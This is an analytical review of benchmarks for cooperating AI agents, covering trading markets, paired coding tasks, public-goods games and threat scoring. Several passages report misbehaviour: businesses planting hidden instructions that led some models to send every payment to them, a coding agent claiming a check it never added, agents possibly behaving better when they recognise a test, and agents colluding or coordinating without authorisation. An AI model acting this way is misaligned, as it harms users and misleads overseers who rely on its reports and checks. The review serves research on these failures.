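Project Deal and CooperBench have more tangible results than the MIT tournament, where the chairs and rental contracts were imaginary, so nobody had to live with a bad deal. In Project Deal, colleagues handed over the belongings their agents had sold. In CooperBench, two coding agents have to produce working software.

### A week of trading in one office

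*Project Deal* (2026) is Anthropic's own account of a market it ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, where 69 employees volunteered to let its Claude models trade for them. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought.

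The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's chat program. The system gave them turns at random, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, and employees could not intervene or approve deals once trading began.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one of the all-Opus versions, and they didn't find out which one until they had filled in a survey about all four.

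In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer. That is about 5.4 purchases and sales per person. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he could have prevented if the agent had asked him first.

The $4,000 that changed hands is a poor measure of how much people gained. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. The buyer and seller's combined gain was the same both times, and the choice of model only affected how they divided it.

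### What a stronger agent was worth

Participants in the mixed runs were randomly assigned a model, so these runs allow a fair comparison. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
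| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when selling, all four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, all four runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. The number of deals is the most reliable result. The prices cover only completed sales, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities. If so, the price figures overstate its advantage.

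Some of Opus's extra deals may also have been ones that people with Haiku would otherwise have made. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer than the average of 199 for the other three. This is no evidence that a market trades more when everyone has the stronger agent, although one of the other three runs was also all-Opus.

The negotiating instructions people gave their agents made little measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. With only 69 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

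### Whether people noticed

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The most direct evidence comes from 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

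But 28 people are too few to settle the question. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred the same model. Even if two-thirds of all users would prefer their Opus results, a survey of this size would detect that preference less than 40% of the time.

Employees also rated how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. This is weak evidence too, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. But the employees could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary customer would see only one. If the difference was hard to spot in the survey, it would probably be harder to spot in a real market.

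Project Deal establishes that agents can complete a large number of small trades for real people without supervision. It also gives good evidence that the stronger model had an advantage in this market. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and using money from their employer. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The results therefore can't show how such agents would deal with a professional seller or a fraudster. They also can't show how many people would want such a service, although 46% of those asked said they would pay for it.

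### A market with known preferences

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a larger market with invented customers and businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, compares their proposals and pays. A summary of the work on Microsoft's website describes experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

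Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as empanadas and free parking, and a purchase is satisfactory only if it includes all of them. The main score, consumer welfare, is the total value of the purchases to customers minus what they paid. The designers chose these values, so they can calculate the best possible result. Anthropic couldn't do this because it didn't know exactly how much each employee valued an item such as a snowboard.

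The best models came close to the optimum when they started with the three most suitable businesses. But consumer welfare fell for every model tested as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. It fell from about 1,800 to 600 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1,850 to 1,700 for GPT-4.1.

Bansal and colleagues' main finding is that agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. GPT-4o did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. They estimate that this makes responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. In a market like this, a restaurant could win more customers by replying sooner than by improving its food. The selection rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 choices, which is enough to show a strong preference but not to measure it precisely.

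A sale in Project Deal shows what an agent can gain from competing offers. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and agreed to $35 after a buyer bargained.

Microsoft's team also had businesses try to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards or instructions hidden in messages. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses when faced with hidden instructions, while a Claude Sonnet model resisted every attempt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

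Consumer welfare leaves out the businesses' profits, so a higher score can mean that agents found better matches or just got lower prices.

### Two features, one code base

Unlike a shopping agent, which can turn to another seller, two agents editing the same program have to fit their work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two coding agents a feature to add to the same code base, taken from one of 12 open-source libraries. To build each pool of features, the researchers start with a change that a real contributor proposed, then write more features that affect the same part of the code. Each pair of features in a pool makes one task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. The 34 pools give 652 tasks in total.

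The features have to be compatible but awkward to combine. For each pool, the testers wrote one solution that includes all the features and passes all their tests, so every task can be solved. In 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict. The features are fairly small, averaging about 52 changed lines, so that coordination is the main difficulty.

One task involves Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. One of its functions can group a list of users by city. One agent must add a setting that determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other must add one that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function. Git, the standard program for combining programmers' changes, reports a conflict if two people edit those lines separately.

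The agents work on separate copies of the code and see only their own assignments, but they can message each other at any time. Each can take up to 100 actions. The testers then merge the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. If a conflict remains, the pair fails. Otherwise, the testers run both features' tests on the merged program, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The agents may divide the work differently, as long as the final program has both features.

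### The cost of working as a pair

Khatua and colleagues also give both features to a single agent to measure how much having to coordinate lowers the success rate. The model, features and tests stay the same, so weaker coding ability alone can't explain a lower score for the pair. The table converts the paper's counts of successful tasks into percentages. The last column is the drop relative to the single agent's score.

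| Model | One agent, both features (%) | Two agents (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6 | 5 | 27 |

The relative drop matters because a model that rarely succeeds alone can't fall by many percentage points. Qwen3 30B, for example, falls by less than 2. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%, which seems low, since the success rate across all five models falls from 32% to 17%, or by almost half.

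The comparison doesn't completely isolate social skill. A single agent sees both assignments before it designs anything and never has to merge two versions, so even an excellent pair might do somewhat worse. In a later version of the paper, for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. The handicap of splitting the work can therefore be overcome. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

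In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell as the number of agents grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

### Why the pairs failed

Letting agents send messages barely affected their success. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 28% of tasks with or without messages, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 52% otherwise.

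The Jinja task helps explain why fewer conflicts didn't lead to more successes. The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The setting for "CA" and "ca" should have been off by default. The first agent said so, but the second wrote that it was on, and neither noticed the difference. They had agreed where to put the code but not exactly what it should do. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies failures of this kind, in which separate changes merge without a conflict but the combined program behaves incorrectly.

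Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three causes:

- Wrong expectations about the partner (42%). One agent announced exactly what it would add to a file, and its partner carried on as if that code wouldn't exist.
- Broken commitments (32%). An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
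- Poor communication (26%). An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

The order of these causes is uncertain because it is based on only 50 cases. The causes also overlap, since an agent can't easily tell whether its partner has kept a promise if it can't see the partner's copy of the code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* lists the researchers' suggested remedies, including training that rewards coordination and ways to verify that agents have kept their commitments.

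The successful pairs tended to make specific agreements, though such agreements were rare. These pairs confirmed who would do what, assigned particular lines of code to each agent, or chose between fully described options.

### Newer models

CooperBench (2026), a May report apparently by the same project, tested GPT-5.5. One agent completed 56% of tasks, and two agents sharing their work through Git completed 51%. This 5-point gap is much smaller than GPT-5's 20-point gap and could be due to chance. The agents' tools and the method of combining their changes also differed from those in the GPT-5 test, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

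In a third arrangement, a lead agent combined its partner's work with its own, and both used a shared task list and notepad. These teams completed 61% of tasks, about 10 percentage points more than the pairs without a lead. They beat a single agent by only about 6 points, with a margin of error nearly as large, and took longer. In smaller tests, removing the notepad reduced the success rate from 62% to 33%, and removing the task list reduced it to 42%.

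*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test called ParallACT. Its two agents work for different developers, who may not know about each other. In "contradictory" tasks, both developers' requests require changes to the same code, and merging two correct solutions never works. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants the option of descending order. In "complementary" tasks, the agents have to agree on how their parts connect, such as whether one part sends the other a list or a dictionary. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 tasks.

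| Arrangement | Contradictory (%) | Complementary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents, told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two agents that also know each other's request | 56 | 83 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |

The agents did nearly as well as a single agent when they knew each other's request. Agents that could only send messages could have asked for the same information, but messaging helped them little. The comparison somewhat favors the informed agents, because they were told to solve both problems together.

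These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because merging the two reference solutions never gives a working program in ParallACT's contradictory tasks, while about a quarter of CooperBench's tasks have reference solutions that don't conflict. But Opus 4.8 is a recent model, so its results show that the problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved. Six combinations of open models and coding tools had the same weakness. Their average success on contradictory tasks fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two working separately.

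Taking turns avoids much of the loss, but it would be impractical for a hundred agents because each would have to wait for 99 others. Using a lead agent is another option, but agents from two companies may have no common boss to appoint one.

### Trades and joint products

In Project Deal, a seller's agent that lowers its price still completes a sale, and the price shows how much it conceded. In CooperBench, by contrast, an agent that gives up its feature to avoid a conflict makes the whole task fail. This happened in 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs that shared their work through Git without a lead. The agents copied from each other until both had the same solution, with only one of the two features.

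A failed negotiation in Project Deal also did less damage, because both people kept their money and belongings and their agents could look for another partner. CooperBench's agents share the goal of finishing the same program and have no alternative partner, so its score measures whether they can fit their work together, not how well either would protect its user's interests if they conflicted with the other user's.

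A single score for the finished program also doesn't show which developer's request failed, so Mediratta and colleagues checked each request separately. When two agents took turns, the first developer's request passed its tests in 37% of runs where the second agent overwrote the first agent's work, and in 73% of runs without overwriting. The second developer's request passed about equally often either way.

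Letting agents see the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers with overwriting from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook their partner's work for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

Neither Project Deal nor CooperBench has yet tested agents from different developers together. Project Deal paired two Claude models, and CooperBench's published results are for pairs of the same model. CooperBench's design also allows pairs of different models. A pool of six features would then give 30 tasks instead of 15, because each model could take either feature in a pair.

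## What the tests measure and what they leave out

The table compares thirteen tests by what their published results show. "Yes" means the results measure a property directly, and "part" means they reflect it only indirectly or in only some of the runs. A dash means they don't measure it, sometimes because it can't arise, like a collision in a price negotiation. Deadlock includes impasse. Strangers are partners trained or built separately, and outsiders are affected people who have no agent in the test. Some of the marks are debatable.

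| Test | Collisions | Deadlock | Rule-keeping | Individual gain | Joint gain | Fairness | Success with strangers | Keeping commitments | Resisting exploitation | Effects on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge | Part | – | Yes | Part | Part | – | Part | – | – | – |
| MDrive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| SMGLib's comparison | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
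| Narrow street | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | – | – |
| Hanabi cross-play | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Repeated bargaining games | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Part | – |
| Melting Pot | – | – | – | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | – | Part | – |
| Concordia Contest | – | Part | – | Yes | Part | – | Yes | – | Part | – |
| CoopEval | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Part | – |
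| MIT tournament | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – | Part | – |
| TERMS-Bench | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Part | – | Part | – |
| Project Deal | – | Part | – | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | – | Part | – |
| CooperBench | – | – | – | Part | Yes | – | – | Part | – | – |

The last column is empty, and the commitments column is nearly empty. CooperBench's evidence on broken promises comes from 50 failed attempts that the researchers read. In the other tests, an agent rarely gets the chance to break a promise. CoopEval enforces contracts automatically, and the MIT negotiations ended once the two sides agreed, so neither side had to deliver anything.

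### Why an agent yielded

Even a "yes" in the table may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave next time. Suppose northbound cars have priority on a narrow street, and three southbound cars each wait for a northbound one. Car A follows the rule. Car B waits for any oncoming car. Car C hasn't detected the other car, and stopped because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. All three get the same score, and a tester can tell them apart only by changing the scene.

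| | Other car has priority | Tested car has priority | No other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, follows the rule | Waits | Goes | Goes |
| Car B, always cautious | Waits | Waits | Goes |
| Car C, misreads the scene | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Two cars like B would deadlock, and C might drive into the northbound car's path as soon as the shadow moved.

A behavioural audit applies this idea systematically, by varying the circumstances and recording what the agent does rather than the reward it gets. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) proposes one for its 20 games, in which agents repeatedly decide how much of a budget to put into a joint effort. Pant and Yu argue that two agents with the same average reward may react very differently to exploitation or to a partner that fails. For example, three agents might all contribute half their budget when their partner does. If the partner then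 contributes nothing, one might carry on as before, another stop contributing, and the third contribute more to make up for it.

The published audit has two parts. In one, all agents contribute the same share, which rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. At four of these levels, one agent also halves its contribution while the others keep theirs the same. Pant and Yu call the result exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. In the other part, all agents normally contribute half, but one stops early, late or gradually, or contributes nothing for the whole game. Stopping abruptly partway through was never exploitative in 504 tests. Tapering off over the last fifth of the game was exploitative in 6 of the 20 games, but the gain was at most 0.41%.

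These results describe the games, though, not the trained agents. The audit plays fixed contributions instead of letting the agents choose, so 18 different programs got identical classifications in the first part. Pant and Yu acknowledge that this part measures a property of the game. To find out why an agent cooperates, a tester would have to script only the partners and let the agent respond.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. When all six contribute an equal share of the 120 units, each keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better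 for the group only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at different levels of risk, but they hardly changed their contributions.

The scripted partners made this rigidity easier to see. If all five partners always contribute 4, they fill the pool in six rounds without the tested model's help. If they always contribute 0, the pool ends up at least 80 short whatever the model does. The model earns most by contributing nothing in both cases, but none of the five models tested did so. In a group with copies of themselves, most of these models would have looked like reliable cooperators.

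Part of the explanation is the prompt, which included a statement that the group "must" reach the target and a hint at an equal split, but no goal for the player. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less than before when the risk was zero. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

Test software can record a move that the model never chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier results after finding that a length limit had made some models return empty answers, which their software silently replaced with fixed moves. If the replacement is the cooperative move, a model that fails to answer will look considerate. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from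 cut-off answers. The error also invalidated the whole published profile of one model, Kimi K2.

### Partners outside the sample

Suppose an agent succeeds with all ten partners in a test, and these are a random sample of the partners it will meet later. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still fail with up to 26% of those future partners. Playing a thousand more games against the same ten wouldn't lower this limit. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because designers choose partners by hand or take whichever contestants sign up.

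An agent's results depend on the game as well as its partners. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a live competition between language-model agents, with 29,571 games in four text-based settings. It concludes that leaderboards from such competitions don't measure one stable ability across settings. An agent's overall rank can therefore hide that it does well in one kind of game and badly in another.

Huynh and colleagues show how the mix of agents can change which one looks best. In their game, whoever contributes less than the rest of the group earns more than they do, unless catastrophe is certain and everyone ends up with nothing. If five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, the pool of 118 misses the target. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the sixth player then averages 2.2 units and the others average 2. A ranking within the group would put the sixth player first, even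 though it caused the failure and all six would have kept 20 units if it had contributed 2 more.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. In a population of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least. In larger populations, where groups formed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its share if the risk was moderate or high.

Partners can also change during an encounter, which a fixed background population doesn't capture. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), people and language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that switched strategy halfway through. The models adapted more slowly than the people did. An average score over the whole game could hide this slower adaptation if a model did well enough before the switch.

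### Threats and retaliation

An agent that wants a better deal can threaten its partner as well as persuade it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents could come into conflict, but few of the tests score how agents handle them. Some of TERMS-Bench's counterparts sound threatening, but the worst they can do is refuse a deal. In some Melting Pot games, players can zap one another, but the main score reflects zapping only through its effect on the tested agents' rewards.

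Threats are also hard to score fairly. Suppose an agent demands 5 points from its partner and threatens to destroy 10 of the partner's points if it refuses, though doing so would lose the agent 2 points of its own. If the partner believes the threat, it expects to save 5 points by giving in, so a test with a single encounter would reward giving in. But once other agents learn that the partner gives in, they have a reason to threaten it too. After giving in twice, it has lost 10 points, the same as if it had refused once and the threat had been carried out. If other agents know that it never gives in, they gain nothing by threatening it and lose 2 points if they carry out the threat.

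Keeping a commitment isn't always desirable. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can use the ability to make firm commitments to threaten others, and also to defend against threats, as when someone refuses on principle to negotiate with terrorists. A test that rewarded agents for keeping every commitment would reward an agent for carrying out an extortion threat.

Retaliation is similarly ambiguous. Conditional cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on punishing a cheat, but in the bargaining games some agents punished partners that only had a different idea of fairness. A useful test would record what provoked the punishment, how much damage it did and whether it stopped once the partner cooperated again. A final score combines all of this with everything else that happened in the game.

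### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may have read about the Prisoner's Dilemma thousands of times, so its answer may come from memory. Pechon-Elkins and Chun raise this problem about older tests of whether models understand what others believe. They say these tests often measure recognition of familiar material. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Its score would then be too favourable, even if the test had realistic partners and a sensible scoring rule.

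Designers have mostly dealt with the problem of models relying on memory. Tewolde and colleagues gave the moves in CoopEval neutral labels, such as A0 and A1, and the MIT organisers told their model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation. But a page of rules with moves labelled this way still looks like a test.

Huynh and colleagues compared a prompt that named the game as a social dilemma with one that used neutral wording, such as "a shared account" for the pool. The change made little difference to what the models contributed, so the name probably didn't make them cooperate. However, both prompts set out the rules of an artificial game, and a model could have recognised either as a test.

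In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player gets a secret number and may claim to have a higher one. Describing the game differently raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's at about 59%. A model's apparent honesty can therefore depend on how the game is described, though the change doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini recognised a test.

A direct check would be to give an agent the same decision in an obvious test and in what looks like ordinary work. One comparison wouldn't be enough, because the agent might be reacting to the wording. The tester would need several wordings of each setting, and the agent's choices would have to differ more between the two settings than between wordings of the same one.

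### When cooperation is the problem

A high cooperation score is good only if people want the agents to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Cars making way for an ambulance pull over to opposite sides and block it |
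| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | Fishing agents empty the lake that they share |
| Collusion | Different or the same | Competition or independence | Rival sellers' pricing programs keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues showed how two AI agents can fail to coordinate, using two versions of GPT-3.5, an old language model. They trained one to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other to do so by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how badly two good rules can combine, but it doesn't measure how often such failures would happen, because the researchers picked rules that clash.

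Their definition of conflict covers any outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient when the agents' interests partly differ, so it includes failed price negotiations as well as wars. One of their examples is GovSim, a simulation in which language models share fish, pasture or the right to pollute. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

The example of collusion comes from real petrol markets in Germany, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

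The tests in the table mostly detect the other two failures. Hanabi and CooperBench can reveal miscoordination, while CoopEval and the negotiation tests can reveal conflict. Most of these tests would score collusion as a success. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents per litre. If both margins rise by 28% and sales stay the same, the stations together earn €56 more a day. Their joint score would improve, but drivers would pay the whole €56. A score that also counted the drivers' losses would show no gain, and it would show a net loss if higher prices made some people drive less.

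Unwanted cooperation can also undermine safety checks. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, which fails if the two work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was not a test of cooperation, found that agents at OpenAI had coordinated without authorisation and that some had given up their own tasks for the group (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

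Testers could include situations where the agent should refuse. TERMS-Bench does something similar by including negotiations with no acceptable price. A test for collusion might have one seller's agent invite another to fix prices, and count a refusal as a success. An agent that cooperated with everyone would fail this test, even if it did well in Hanabi.

### Whether scores predict behaviour in deployment

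The most useful evidence would be a study that tested agents, tracked them in ordinary use and checked whether the high scorers behaved better there. No such study appears to exist for any of the thirteen tests. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for research on how well such tests match real deployments.

The closest work concerns agents that mostly work alone. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, combines fourteen studies based on one test of industrial agents with evidence from seven earlier tests. He argues that rankings by overall score don't carry over to unfamiliar settings. He proposes judging a ranking by its predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks inside and outside the sample used to test them. A correlation of 1 means the order stays the same, and one near 0 means the first ranking is almost no help in predicting the second.

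The Concordia Contest allows a rough calculation of this kind, because six agents played both against the organisers' partners and against one another. The correlation between their two Elo rankings is about −0.14, so doing well in the first round was no guide to the final. Ranking the final by voting methods instead gives a correlation of about 0.26, but six agents are far too few for a precise estimate. In TERMS-Bench, the correlation was 0.90 when only the products and prices changed. The two contests differ in many ways, but these results fit the suspicion that changing the partners alters a ranking more than changing the setting does.

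Both figures compare one test with another, so a high value wouldn't establish that a score predicts behaviour in deployment. For Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu instead modelled four of their games on real business relationships and scored how closely the simulations followed the historical record. The game based on Samsung and Sony's joint venture in LCD screens scored 59 out of 60. But Pant and Yu also used historical sources to choose the game's settings, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. People ran both companies, so the match also can't show whether an AI agent that does well in the game would do well in business.

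A proper study would be difficult mainly because serious failures are rare. Suppose one fleet of driverless cars deadlocks in 1 of every 1,000 meetings with other companies' cars, and another in 2 of every 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need records of about 23,500 meetings for each fleet. The companies would also have to record deadlocks in the same way and leave their software unchanged during the study.
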